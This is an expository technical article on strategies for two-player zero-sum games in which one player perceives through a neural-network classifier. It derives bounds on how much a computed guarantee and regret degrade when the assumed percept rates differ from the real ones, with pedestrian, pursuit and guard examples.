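# How strategies computed for games hold up when the neural perception model is wrong

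## Solving a game when one player sees through a neural network

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Game theory can give a player in such a game a strategy that guarantees a minimum expected payoff, however skilful or well informed the opponent is. Researchers have applied this idea to poker, security patrols and vehicles that must avoid a collision whatever a pedestrian does.

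To follow a strategy, a player must first recognise the situation it is in. Robots and vehicles increasingly do this with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to example data. The network takes in sensor readings and outputs one of a few labels, such as "likely to cross" for a pedestrian at the kerb, but sometimes the label is wrong. Methods now exist for solving a game in which one player has only these labels to rely on. The resulting guarantee already allows for the network's errors, provided that the labels follow the same pattern in use as in the calculation. If they don't, the player may get less than the guarantee, and an opponent has a reason to steer play towards the situations where the difference is greatest.

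A percept is the discrete label that the network outputs and the strategy acts on. The percept rates are the real probabilities of each percept given the true state of the world when the system is in use (papers in the field also call them emission probabilities or the observation kernel). The perception model is what the designer assumes, when solving the game, about which percepts each true state produces and how often. Mismatch is any difference between the perception model and the real percept rates.

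### Value, guarantee and belief

Let player 1 be the one who wants a high payoff. Once player 1 has fixed a strategy, the opponent's most damaging reply is the best response, and the expected payoff that remains is the strategy's guarantee. A minimax strategy is one whose guarantee is as high as possible. The value of the game is the expected payoff when both sides play minimax strategies. With σ₁ and σ₂ for the two strategies and E for the expected payoff,

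V = sup over σ₁ of [ inf over σ₂ of E(σ₁, σ₂) ] = inf over σ₂ of [ sup over σ₁ of E(σ₁, σ₂) ].

The equality means that the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee is also the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. Minimax strategies are often randomized, because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice.

If a designer solves the game with a wrong perception model, the resulting strategy is minimax for a different game from the one being played. The regret from mismatch is the value of the true game minus what that strategy guarantees in the true game.

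Most applications involve many moves. In a stochastic game, the two players choose actions at the same time, their actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step brings a reward r. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the total payoff is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …. The game is partially observable if a player receives only an observation that depends on the state, not the state itself. That player has to rely on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states computed from its past observations and actions.

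If both players have partial information, each needs a belief about the other's belief, and so on without end. A one-sided game avoids this regress by giving the opponent full information, including the first player's percepts, from which the opponent can work out the first player's belief. This assumption is also cautious, because a fully informed opponent can do anything a less informed one can. Any guarantee against a fully informed opponent therefore also holds against a less informed one.

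### The neuro-symbolic game

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) defined the model on which the rest of the subject builds. It is a one-sided game in which player 1 perceives a continuous world only through a trained classifier. Yan and colleagues, a group at Oxford and Glasgow, call the game neuro-symbolic because a neural network handles perception while explicit symbolic rules handle decisions. They first posted the paper in October 2023 and revised it in June 2024. The game extends a one-player model that the same group had introduced a few months earlier in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023).

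In each round, the world is in some exact state, such as a set of coordinates. Player 1 knows its own local state (its speed, say) and its current percept, while Player 2 knows everything. Both choose an action. The local state and the world then change according to known probabilities, and the network maps the new state of the world to a new percept. The network outputs a probability for each possible percept, but the model keeps only the most probable one and has a rule for ties, so each exact state always produces the same percept.

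To update its belief, player 1 moves every state it considers possible forward one step, using the known dynamics and an assumed strategy for the opponent. It then removes each resulting state for which the network would have output a different percept from the one received, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

With uncountably many states, a zero-sum game of this kind may have no value, because the two sides of the equation above can differ. Yan and colleagues consider only games that have a value.

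### From the network to polyhedra

A computer cannot handle infinitely many states one at a time, so the method of Yan and colleagues groups them into regions. It derives these regions from the network rather than from a grid, because the borders between the network's labels are irregular and rarely follow grid lines.

The classifier consists of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For a neuron in the first layer, the border between on and off is a straight line in a plane of inputs, or a flat surface in more dimensions. The inputs that produce a given combination of on and off neurons form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, within which the network is linear. Each label's score is therefore linear there, so the border where one label overtakes another is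 also flat. Together, the neuron and label borders divide the continuous space into finitely many polyhedra, each with a single percept.

The exact calculation scales poorly because of the number of combinations. In the talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) said it takes on the order of 2ⁿ computation, where n is the number of neurons that are on for some inputs and off for others. The published games therefore use tiny networks. The classifier in the pursuit game below has one hidden layer of 14 neurons.

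For any division of the states into regions, there must also be a finer division in which all states in a region earn the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each of the original regions. This assumption lets the solver compute one number for each region instead of one for each point.

### Closing in on the value

The solver is a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which others had already adapted to one-sided games with finitely many states. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief and narrows the gap between them at the beliefs that matter. The procedure has five steps.

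1. Begin with crude bounds. If a capture pays 100 and β is 0.7, no strategy can earn more than 100/(1 − 0.7) = 333.33, so this is a safe upper bound, and zero is a safe lower one.
2. At the current belief, solve a one-move game by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The immediate reward enters exactly, and the bound stands in for everything that comes later. Do this once with the lower bound and once with the upper.
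3. Use the two solutions to tighten both bounds at this belief. The lower bound gains a new function that is constant on each polyhedron, and the upper bound gains a new pair of belief and value.
4. Move to the next belief, choosing the combination of action and percept for which the remaining gap, weighted by its probability, exceeds the permitted gap by the most. The permitted gap grows with depth, since discounting shrinks the effect of distant errors. With β at 0.7, a gap of up to about 35 times the final tolerance is acceptable ten moves ahead.
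5. When no gap is too large, go back up the path, tightening the bounds again at each belief, and start over from the initial belief.

The procedure ends when the gap between the two bounds at the initial belief is at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses. Yan and colleagues proved that it always ends and that the true value lies between the bounds throughout. A user who stops early therefore still has valid but wider bounds.

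Step 3 takes the most computation. To update a region, the solver computes where the dynamics carry it, cuts the result along the percept borders and the borders between pieces of the existing lower bound, and projects these cuts back onto the original region, so the number of pieces grows with every pass.

The proof that the upper bound is valid depends on how much the value can change when the belief changes. Total variation distance measures the change in belief. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Yan and colleagues showed that the values of two beliefs at distance d differ by at most d × (U − L), where U and L are the highest and lowest conceivable total payoffs. This result compares two starting beliefs within one correctly modelled game, so bounds on the loss from a wrong perception model need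 separate proofs. It is also a weak bound. In the pursuit game U − L is 333.33 and the value is below 7, so a distance of 0.02 already allows a change as large as the whole value.

HSVI bounds the game's value but doesn't by itself give a convenient rule for play. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) provides one. During play, player 1 tracks its belief and one function taken from the stored lower bound. At each move, it solves a single linear program to find the probabilities of its actions. Yan, Santos and colleagues proved that this strategy secures player 1 at least the game's value minus ε against every opponent. The question is whether that guarantee still holds when the perception model is wrong.

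### A pedestrian and a vehicle

In the first of two examples in the 2023 paper, player 1 is a vehicle approaching a crossing. Its speed lies between 0 and 30 km/h in steps of 3, and it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Player 2, a pedestrian, sees everything and decides at each step whether to cross or turn back. Yan and colleagues trained the classifier on a public dataset of pedestrian behaviour. It takes the pedestrian's two latest positions relative to the vehicle and outputs "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. Each step with the pedestrian inside a small zone in front of the vehicle carries a penalty of 200.

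Treating a pedestrian as an adversary who wants the crash covers the worst case, though it is unrealistic. A strategy that is safe against such a person is safe against anyone who obeys the same laws of motion.

Yan and colleagues then simulated the computed strategies with a pedestrian who simply crosses. In many cases the vehicle had a safe strategy. In one run the classifier detected early that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the vehicle avoided the crash. From another starting point the classifier detected this much later, too late for the vehicle to brake in time, and the solver found no strategy that was always safe.

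The numerical bounds give limited information about safety. For one starting point, with β at 0.7, the upper bound stayed at 666.67 and the lower bound reached 620.54 after two hours. The upper bound equals 200/(1 − 0.7), which suggests that each step without a crash adds 200 to the score, before discounting by β. If so, a single step in the crash zone five moves after the start would lower the score by about 34. That is less than the gap of 46 between the bounds, so the lower bound alone would not rule out such a step.

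### A pursuer and an evader

The second example takes place on a square with sides of length 3, divided into nine cells. A pursuer tries to end up in the same cell as an evader and earns 100 each time it does. The evader knows both positions exactly. The pursuer perceives only its own cell, through a neural network that takes its coordinates as input. It cannot perceive the evader, so its beliefs about the evader come entirely from reasoning about where a clever evader would go.

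With a fairly precise network and β at 0.7, the lower and upper bounds on the value were 5.07 and 9.18 after 15 minutes, and 5.28 and 6.63 after two hours. The later paper reports bounds of 5.07 and 6.07 for a variant of the game. For comparison, one certain capture after eight moves would be worth 5.8, so the pursuer can count on only a small payoff.

Yan and colleagues also trained a coarser network, whose cell borders match the true ones poorly, and solved the game again. In simulation, the pursuer starts in the middle cell, but its network places it in a corner. It then moves to an edge cell, and the network again outputs a corner cell. The available actions depend on the percept (in a perceived corner, moves that would leave the square are forbidden), so the pursuer explores less of the board. The evader moves to cells that the pursuer will never visit and stays there. At one point the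 pursuer's percept almost coincides with the area where it believes the evader to be, but it makes no capture because it is actually elsewhere.

In the simulations, the pursuer did clearly worse with the coarser network, but the reported bounds can't be used to measure the difference. The only run that converged before the time limit used the coarser network. It converged in three minutes because the pursuer could reach fewer regions, and it gave bounds of 34.97 and 35.97 at a discount factor of 0.99. The runs with the better network used discount factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and values under different discount factors are not comparable.

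### Inaccuracy is not mismatch

The pursuer's perception model is correct even when the evader succeeds against the coarser network, because the solver worked from that network's own polyhedra and so accounted for all its errors. When the network outputs a corner cell, the pursuer's belief covers every position that produces that output, including the part of the middle cell where the pursuer actually is. The pursuer does badly because its percepts carry little information and restrict its moves, but it still receives the payoff the solver calculated. The published runs pair each network with its own strategy, so they do not test what happens when the model is wrong. Such a test would compute the strategy with the precise network and then play it with the coarser one.

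A game small enough to solve by hand shows the difference. An evader hides on the left or right. A network then outputs "left" or "right", and the pursuer searches one side, scoring 1 for finding the evader and 0 otherwise. Each pair of rates in the table gives the probability that the network's output is correct when the evader is on the left and when the evader is on the right.

| Rates assumed | Real rates | Promised payoff | Guarantee in use | Value of the true game | Regret from mismatch |
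|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

A network that is wrong nine times in ten does no harm if the pursuer knows this, because the pursuer can search the opposite side. A network that is weak only on the right lowers the value to 0.69, even when the pursuer models its errors correctly. The pursuer's best strategy is then to always trust the percept "right" and to trust the percept "left" with probability 10/13. The same thing happens with the coarser network in the pursuit game.

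The last two rows show the effect of mismatch. A pursuer who wrongly believes the network is 90% accurate on both sides follows every percept, so the evader hides on the right and the payoff is 0.60 instead of the supposedly guaranteed 0.90. Of that shortfall, 0.21 is due to the poor network, and no strategy could have recovered it. The remaining 0.09 is regret from mismatch. A pursuer who is too pessimistic expects 0.69 and gets at least that, so its guarantee holds. Yet its regret is larger, because it distrusts percepts that it could have relied on. Regret and the shortfall from a guarantee therefore have to be measured separately.

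### Where the camera went

In the formal model of a neuro-symbolic game, the network's input is the state of the world, although descriptions of these games usually mention images. The pedestrian classifier takes positions in metres, and the pursuer's network takes exact coordinates. On a real vehicle, a camera would record the street, a detector would draw a box around the pedestrian, and further software would convert the box into a position. The game assumes that all these steps work perfectly.

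The omission matters particularly for this classifier, which generally outputs "unlikely to cross" if the pedestrian's second position is no nearer to the vehicle's path than the first. The difference between the two positions is small when a person is standing at the kerb or just setting off. If the detector's bounding boxes jitter by a similar amount, the percept can flip, and the solved game does not model this.

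Errors in the perception model can have severe consequences because the model is deterministic. If a real percept differs from the one the model assigns to the true state, the belief update gives that state a probability of exactly zero, whereas a model that allowed for error would give it a small probability. Later updates can bring the true state back only if another state in the belief happens to lead to it. If no state in the belief fits the percept, the update divides zero by zero and produces no belief. In their 2024 paper, Yan and colleagues prove that the true state always remains in the pursuer's belief, because the pursuer assumes that the evader might take any action. This protects the belief against unexpected actions by the evader, but the proof does not cover unexpected percepts from the network.

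*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) treats the camera and the neural network together as a black box, described by a table that gives the probability of each percept for each true state. One could instead model the camera explicitly by making light, weather and road surface part of the state, but Scarbro and Mangal regard the relation between a state and the raw image as extremely difficult to model directly. Their setting has only one player, and they use the table to build a shield, a runtime component that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe enough. The same kind of table can serve as the perception model of a game, but its probabilities have to come from labelled data and can therefore be wrong.

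### How the percept rates come to differ

One of Scarbro and Mangal's test cases is an aircraft that taxis along a runway and uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line. Its designers collect images taken at known positions and count how often each percept occurs at each distance. The numbers below are illustrative.

Finite-data error arises because a rate computed from a limited sample is only an estimate. Suppose the designers have 50 images from the edge of the runway and the network is right on all of them, so the estimated error rate is zero. A network that errs 5% of the time would also make no mistakes in about 8% of such samples. More images from the same source reduce finite-data error.

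Deployment shift is a change in the percept rates between data collection and use. If the designers took all their pictures at midday and the aircraft taxis towards a low sun, the network may misestimate the same distance far more often than before. Taking more midday pictures would not help. Scarbro and Mangal count finite-data error as a form of deployment shift because estimated probabilities never exactly match those in use. Separating the two is more useful here because confidence intervals from the data cover only finite-data error.

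Control-based shift occurs when the system visits states at different frequencies than in the data because the strategy or the opponent has changed, while the percept rates for each state stay the same. Suppose the network is right 99% of the time near the centre line and 80% of the time near the edge. If a careful pilot spends 95% of the time near the centre, the network's overall accuracy is 98%. If a new controller spends half its time near the edge, accuracy drops to 89.5%, even though the network and the light are the same.

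Control-based shift does not affect a perception model that lists percept rates for each state, but it can undermine one that records only overall accuracy. This matters in a game because the opponent influences which states occur and will favour those where perception is poor. The minimax calculation already considers every such choice, provided that the rates for each state are right. However, an opponent can lead play into states that the data barely cover, where finite-data error is largest. Also, if a "state" in the model covers a cell of positions, a new strategy can change where in the cell the aircraft tends to be, which can change the cell's percept rates. Control-based shift at the level of exact positions then becomes mismatch in the coarser model.

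### What the same group has done since

Parker (2025), from the same group, listed the assumption of a correct model as a caveat to the whole approach in the talk *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, and used a small robot example to show that slight changes in transition probabilities can make an "optimal" strategy sub-optimal. In a May 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska still presented the neuro-symbolic games through the two papers already described. She also described a robot that moves through a crowd under a shield with statistical error margins, but those margins apply to predictions of where pedestrians will walk.

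Two papers from 2026 address wrong models in games. In January, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaced each exact transition probability with an interval and computed strategies that are optimal when an imaginary extra player, "nature", picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. For zero-sum games, this reduces to an ordinary two-player game in which nature sides with the opponent. In September, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) showed how to learn such uncertainty sets from repeated play. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of states and with 1/ε².

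Both papers concern uncertain transitions in finite games where the players see the true state and there is no neural network. Their method does not carry over directly to uncertain perception, even though a percept is part of player 1's state and an uncertain percept could be treated as an uncertain transition. A strategy in these games may depend on the full state, so the solution would let player 1 act on information that the network fails to deliver. A robust strategy for a player with uncertain perception, meaning one optimised for the worst perception model in a stated set, must depend only on what that player can observe.

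## Proofs for one-move zero-sum games

In a one-move game, a wrong perception model can do only limited harm, and a designer can calculate the limit from two numbers. First, the state is set by chance or chosen by the opponent. The network then gives player 1 a percept, player 1 acts on it, and the payoff depends on the state and both players' actions. Player 1's strategy is minimax under the perception model, but the real percept rates may differ from the model's.

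### The basic bound

The first number, R, is the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. The second, ε, measures the mismatch as the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the model's percept probabilities and the real ones. It is unrelated to the solver's tolerance, which is usually also written ε.

Now hold the state and both players' strategies fixed. Each percept y leads to some expected payoff f(y), and the mismatch changes only how often each percept occurs. Some percepts become more common and others rarer, so an amount of probability no greater than ε moves from one group to the other. At worst, all of it moves from the percept with the highest payoff to the one with the lowest. With q for the modelled probabilities and p for the real ones,

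size of the change in payoff = |Σ f(y) · (p(y) − q(y))| ≤ (max f − min f) × ε ≤ Rε.

The same limit holds for the average over all states, because in a one-move game the percept arrives after the state and cannot alter it. (In longer games player 1's reaction to a percept affects later states, so errors can accumulate.)

Let V be the value computed with the model. Player 1's strategy earns at least V against every opponent in the modelled game, so by the limit above on each pair of strategies, it earns at least V − Rε against every opponent in the real game.

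Bounding the regret also requires an upper bound on what player 1 could have secured with the right model. In the modelled game, the opponent has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most V, whatever player 1 does. The same strategy holds player 1 to at most V + Rε in the real game, so the true value is at most V + Rε. The regret from mismatch is therefore at most (V + Rε) − (V − Rε) = 2Rε.

Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel (2009), in *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change*, proved these results for games in which chance draws the state and each player learns only part of it. They studied changes in the probabilities of the draw, which include changes in percept rates if the percept counts as part of the draw. Their payoffs run from −M to M, so R is 2M.

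The bound is easiest to interpret when the payoff is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for a crash. R is then 1, and a mismatch ε of 0.01 adds at most one percentage point to the probability of a crash. This is useful for a system that is allowed to fail one time in ten, but if the system is allowed to fail only once in a million decisions, ε would have to be around one in a million for the bound to be useful.

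The bound is far too pessimistic for some strategies. If a vehicle brakes on both "likely" and "very likely to cross", a network that confuses these two labels does no harm, however large ε is. Comparing how often each action follows each state is enough to bound how far the guarantee falls, as long as the opponent cannot react to the percept itself.

The bound also applies to the average loss over all percepts, so the loss after a rare percept can be much larger. Einy and colleagues point out that a strategy within δ of the best on average may lose as much as δ divided by the probability of the information that the player received. If a percept occurs in one decision out of 200, an average loss of 0.5% of the payoff range could mean losing the entire range every time that percept occurs.

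### The guard game

A variant of the earlier search for a hidden evader shows how tight these bounds are. The evader is now an attacker who picks the left or right door of a building, and the pursuer is a guard who gets a signal and goes to one door. The payoff is again 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise. The guard follows the signal. In the model, the signal is 90% correct at each door, but it is actually only 60% correct at the right-hand door.

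The modelled and real probabilities match at the left door. At the right door, the modelled probabilities are 0.1 for "left" and 0.9 for "right", while the real ones are 0.4 and 0.6, so the total variation distance is 0.3. Under the bound, the guarantee can drop from 90% to as low as 60%. An attacker who always picks the right door causes exactly this drop, so no smaller bound on the drop is possible in general.

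What should the guard have done? After the signal "right", the guard should go right, because only one attack in ten on the left door produces that signal. After the signal "left", let the guard go left with probability x. The chances of catching the attacker are then

- at the left door, 0.9x;
- at the right door, 0.6 + 0.4(1 − x) = 1 − 0.4x.

A higher x raises the guard's chance of success at the left door and lowers it at the right. The attacker will choose the door where that chance is lower, so the guard does best when the two chances are equal. This gives the solution stated earlier, x = 10/13, and a guarantee of 9/13, or 69.2%.

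To see that no strategy secures more for the guard, suppose the attacker goes left with probability 4/13 and right with probability 9/13. The probability of a left attack with the signal "left" is 4/13 × 0.9 = 3.6/13, and the probability of a right attack with the same signal is 9/13 × 0.4 = 3.6/13. After "left", both doors are therefore equally likely to be under attack, so either choice contributes 3.6/13. After "right", the best choice is the right door, which contributes 9/13 × 0.6 = 5.4/13. The guard's best total is 3.6/13 + 5.4/13 = 9/13, whichever door it chooses after "left". The regret is 9.2 percentage points, far below the 60 allowed by the bound 2Rε.

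| Guard's strategy | All attacks on the left | All attacks on the right | Even split | 95% on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the signal | 90% | 60% | 75% | 88.5% |
| After "left", go left with probability 10/13 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

The last column represents a test set in which 95% of the examples come from the left door, perhaps because most visitors use it. The signal is correct on 88.5% of these examples, which is so close to the assumed 90% that few designers would worry. Following the signal also beats the minimax strategy by 19 points on them, so a designer who compared the two on test data would choose the one with the worse guarantee.

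Following the signal is also better against an attacker who attacks both doors equally often. It remains better as long as fewer than 9/13 of the attacks come at the right door, so it hurts the guard only if the attacker can find the weak door. An attacker could do this by trial and error or by studying a copy of the sensor.

Average accuracy is misleading here because the attacker decides which state occurs. The average mismatch over the test data is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which corresponds to the actual loss of 1.5 points if attacks follow the pattern of the data. If the attacker always goes right, the loss is 20 times as large. A designer can average the mismatch over the states, weighted by how often they occur, when chance picks the state, but only the largest mismatch gives a safe bound when the opponent does.

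In the neuro-symbolic games of Yan and colleagues, each exact state always produces the same percept, so the mismatch in a state is either 0 or 1. Suppose the real border between two labels is a few centimetres from where the model puts it. In the strip between the two borders, the network always outputs the wrong label. If the opponent can stand there, ε is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. If positions arise by chance, only the small probability of landing in the strip matters.

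Regret can come arbitrarily close to 2Rε. Suppose that in the guard's model, the signal is correct 49.9% of the time at both doors. The guard therefore does the opposite of what the signal indicates and expects to catch 50.1% of attackers. If the signal is really correct 60% of the time, the guard catches only 40% of attackers, instead of the 60% it would have caught by following the signal. The regret is 0.2, just under the bound of 2 × 0.101 = 0.202. Such cases arise when two very different strategies have almost the same value in the model, so that a small error determines which one is chosen.

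### Continuity, and models that learn from data

Both bounds shrink with ε, so as the perception model improves in total variation, the computed value approaches the true value and the regret approaches zero. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures*, proved the statement about the value for a very general class of games, in which states and sensor readings may be continuous and both players may have imperfect information. They call the joint probability distribution of the state and both players' readings the information structure. They showed that the value of a zero-sum game with bounded payoffs changes continuously as the information structure changes in total variation, under mild conditions that ensure minimax strategies exist.

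The proof compares two games, A and B, where A has the higher value for player 1. In both games, player 1 uses the minimax strategy from A and the opponent uses the minimax strategy from B. Player 1's payoff in game A is at least the value of A, because player 1's strategy guarantees it, and the payoff in game B is at most the value of B, because the opponent's strategy ensures that. The gap between the values is therefore no larger than the change in this pair's payoff between the games, which is at most Rε. The proof works only if the players' interests are strictly opposed, and the same paper gives a counterexample for games where they are not.

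In the same theorem, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel showed that the value can jump under two looser kinds of convergence between distributions. Under setwise convergence, the probability of each event approaches its limit, but not necessarily at a common speed for all events. Weak convergence requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function approaches its limit, so a reading that shifts by a tiny amount counts as almost unchanged. Their examples come from Yüksel and Linder's *Optimization and Convergence of Observation Channels in Stochastic Control* (2010), whose one-player problems become games if the opponent has only one possible action.

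In the example for weak convergence, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the player guesses it, with a loss equal to the square of the error. The sensor outputs 0 in state 0 and 1/n in state 1. For every n, the player can tell the two readings apart, so the loss is 0. As n grows, the sensor approaches one that always outputs 0. With that sensor, the player's best guess is ½, and the loss is ¼.

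The setwise example uses readings between 0 and 1. In state 0, all readings are equally likely. In state 1, readings fall only in every other one of 2n equal strips. As the strips become finer, the probability of any given set of readings in state 1 approaches its probability in state 0, so the limiting sensor carries no information. Yet for every n, the player can tell that the state is 0 when a reading falls in an unused strip. The player's expected cost is therefore 1/6 for every n, but 1/4 with the limiting sensor. The total variation distance from the limiting sensor is 1/2 for every n, because in state 1 the used strips have probability 1 instead of 1/2.

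A theorem by Yüksel and Linder explains why the sensors in the sequence are better than their limit in both examples. They proved that the lowest achievable cost with the limiting sensor is never below what the costs along the sequence tend to, provided that costs are bounded and, for weak convergence, continuous with a convex set of actions. If the sequence consists of learned models and the limit is the real sensor, the lowest cost computed from the models may remain too low, but any overestimate shrinks to zero in the limit. For zero-sum games, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel could prove a one-sided result of this kind only for sequences in which the information shifts steadily in one player's favour.

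Whether a learned model converges to the true one in total variation depends on what the designer knows about the sensor. Yüksel and Linder consider a sensor whose reading is the state plus random noise. If the noise has a probability density, standard methods can estimate it from samples so that the model converges in total variation. With no such knowledge, no method can guarantee this, and the sample frequencies converge only weakly. Their distance from a continuous distribution stays at its maximum of 1 however many samples there are, because they put all their probability on the observed values, which have probability zero under the continuous distribution.

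This problem can arise if the designer works directly with continuous positions or the network's raw scores, but it does not arise for a finite table of states and percepts. On a finite set the three kinds of convergence are equivalent, so rates estimated by counting approach the true rates in total variation, as long as the data keep covering every state.

A strategy computed from a wrong model may also fail to improve as the model approaches the truth. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives a one-player example with wrong assumed probabilities for the states. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Half the time the sensor outputs it correctly, and otherwise it outputs a random number. The interval is divided into 2n strips, and the designer wrongly believes that the state can lie only in every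 other strip, so treats readings from the remaining strips as pure noise. As the strips become finer, the designer's belief approaches the truth setwise, and hence weakly. But the mean squared error settles at 2/27, or about 0.074, while the right belief would give 0.0625. The designer's model predicts an error of about 0.056.

Noise in the percepts can remove this difficulty. Kara and Yüksel showed that if the percept probabilities change gradually with the state, weak convergence of the assumed state probabilities is enough for the strategy's cost to approach the optimum. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended the result to the value of zero-sum games. A network that always outputs its top label does not meet the gradual-change condition, because its percept changes abruptly at each border between labels.

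### Garbling and the exact distance

Total variation distance can overstate how much a change in perception affects the game's value. If a signal that was right nine times in ten becomes wrong nine times in ten, every percept probability changes, but a player who knows the new rates loses nothing, as in the evader game.

Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, defined a distance that ignores such changes. The distance between two information structures is the largest difference between a game's value under one structure and its value under the other, across all zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1.

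Gensbittel and colleagues found a formula that computes this without going through infinitely many games. It relies on garbling, which means replacing a signal with a random substitute that depends only on the signal. For example, if a signal is correct 90% of the time at both doors and its label is flipped at random 37.5% of the time, the result is correct in 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 60% of cases. A signal that is correct 60% of the time at both doors is therefore a garbling of the better one. In a zero-sum game, garbling a player's signal can never help that player or hurt the opponent.

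Let u and v be two information structures. The largest amount by which the value under v can exceed the value under u is

min over q₁, q₂ of ‖q₁.u − v.q₂‖.

Here q₁.u is u after a garbling of player 1's signal, and v.q₂ is v after a garbling of player 2's signal. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The distance between u and v is the larger of this minimum and the same minimum with u and v exchanged. For finitely many signals, both minimisations are convex problems that standard software can solve.

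Half of the proof follows from the basic bound. Garbling player 1's signal in u can only lower the value of u, and garbling player 2's signal in v can only raise the value of v, so the gap between the values widens or stays the same. The basic bound still limits the gap after any such pair of garblings, so the designer may choose the pair that gives the lowest limit. Since R is 2 for payoffs between −1 and 1, Rε equals the sum of absolute differences.

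For the other half, Gensbittel and colleagues had to show that some games come arbitrarily close to that limit. A garbling, which turns a signal into a random new signal, is the same mathematical object as a randomized strategy, which turns a signal into a random action. Choosing the best garblings is therefore like choosing strategies in a larger game against someone who picks the payoffs, and they used a minimax theorem to show that the limit cannot be improved.

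To illustrate the formula, suppose chance picks one of the two doors with equal probability, and the guard earns 1 for going to that door and −1 otherwise. The value is 0.8 with a signal that is 90% correct at both doors and 0.2 with one that is 60% correct. The difference of 0.6 equals the distance between the two structures, which garbling the weaker signal cannot reduce.

Garbling also tightens the bound on regret in the original guard game. The real signal there is a garbling of the modelled one, produced by changing "left" to "right" 3.75% of the time and "right" to "left" 33.75% of the time. The true value therefore cannot exceed the computed value. Since the guarantee is at most Rε below the computed value, regret is at most Rε instead of 2Rε. The same bound holds whenever the real percepts are a garbled version of the modelled ones, as they would be if dirt on a lens blurred the distinctions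 between labels.

In zero-sum games, nearly perfect perception gives almost the same value as perfect perception. Gensbittel and colleagues proved that if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each player assigns probability at least 1 − δ to some state, the game's value differs by at most 20δ from its value when the state is common knowledge. For δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.02, or 1% of the payoff range of 2.

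They also found that no finite list of information structures can come close to all the others. They constructed an infinite sequence of structures in which both players receive more and more signals, and any two structures in the sequence are at least a fixed distance apart. The proof guarantees a distance of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, though they suspect that the real one is much larger. If the number of states and labels is fixed, however, a finite list of perception models can approximate all the others to any accuracy.

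### Equal values and failed strategies

The value-based distance assumes that both players know the new percept rates and solve the game again. A strategy computed for the old rates may do much worse. Suppose that in the guard's model the signal is correct 90% of the time, and a technician then swaps the wires for "left" and "right" without telling anyone. The value is still 90%, and the value-based distance between the two signals is zero. But a guard who keeps following the signal catches only 10% of attackers. The guarantee has fallen by 0.8, which is exactly the total variation distance between the signals.

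In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, a review of one-player problems, Kara and Yüksel (2024) separate the question of whether the best achievable cost under a slightly wrong model is close to the true best cost from the question of whether the policy that is optimal for the wrong model performs well in the real system. A designer who has already installed a strategy needs an answer to the second question.

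Testing an installed strategy is easy in a finite one-move game. With the strategy fixed, one computes its expected payoff under the new rates against each action the opponent can take. The lowest of these expected payoffs is the strategy's guarantee.

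## Proofs for games with many moves

A wrong percept can cause only one bad action in a one-move game, but in a longer game that action also changes the next state, so one error can affect everything that follows. The mismatch ε, still measured in the worst state, applies at every step.

### How errors accumulate

Coupling is a standard way to compare two random processes. One runs them side by side and arranges the random draws so that they agree as often as possible. Here, one play-out of the game takes its percepts from the perception model and the other takes them from the real percept rates. Player 1 uses the same strategy in both, and so does the opponent. As long as the two histories are identical, both play-outs are in the same state, and one can draw their next percepts so that these differ with probability at most ε. If the percepts agree, the next actions and the next state can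 agree too. The play-outs therefore stay identical through H percepts with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, which gives

probability of any difference within H percepts ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

For ε = 0.02 and H = 20, this is 33%. If a strategy keeps the crash probability below 1% in the modelled game, the bound allows a probability of up to 34% in the real one. For the bound to add no more than one percentage point over 20 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0005.

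For discounted payoffs, let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in a single step. The reward at step t depends on t percepts, so its expected value differs between the two games by at most R × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ), which is at most Rtε. Adding up the steps with their discount weights gives

loss of guarantee ≤ Rε × (1 + 2β + 3β² + …) = Rε/(1 − β)².

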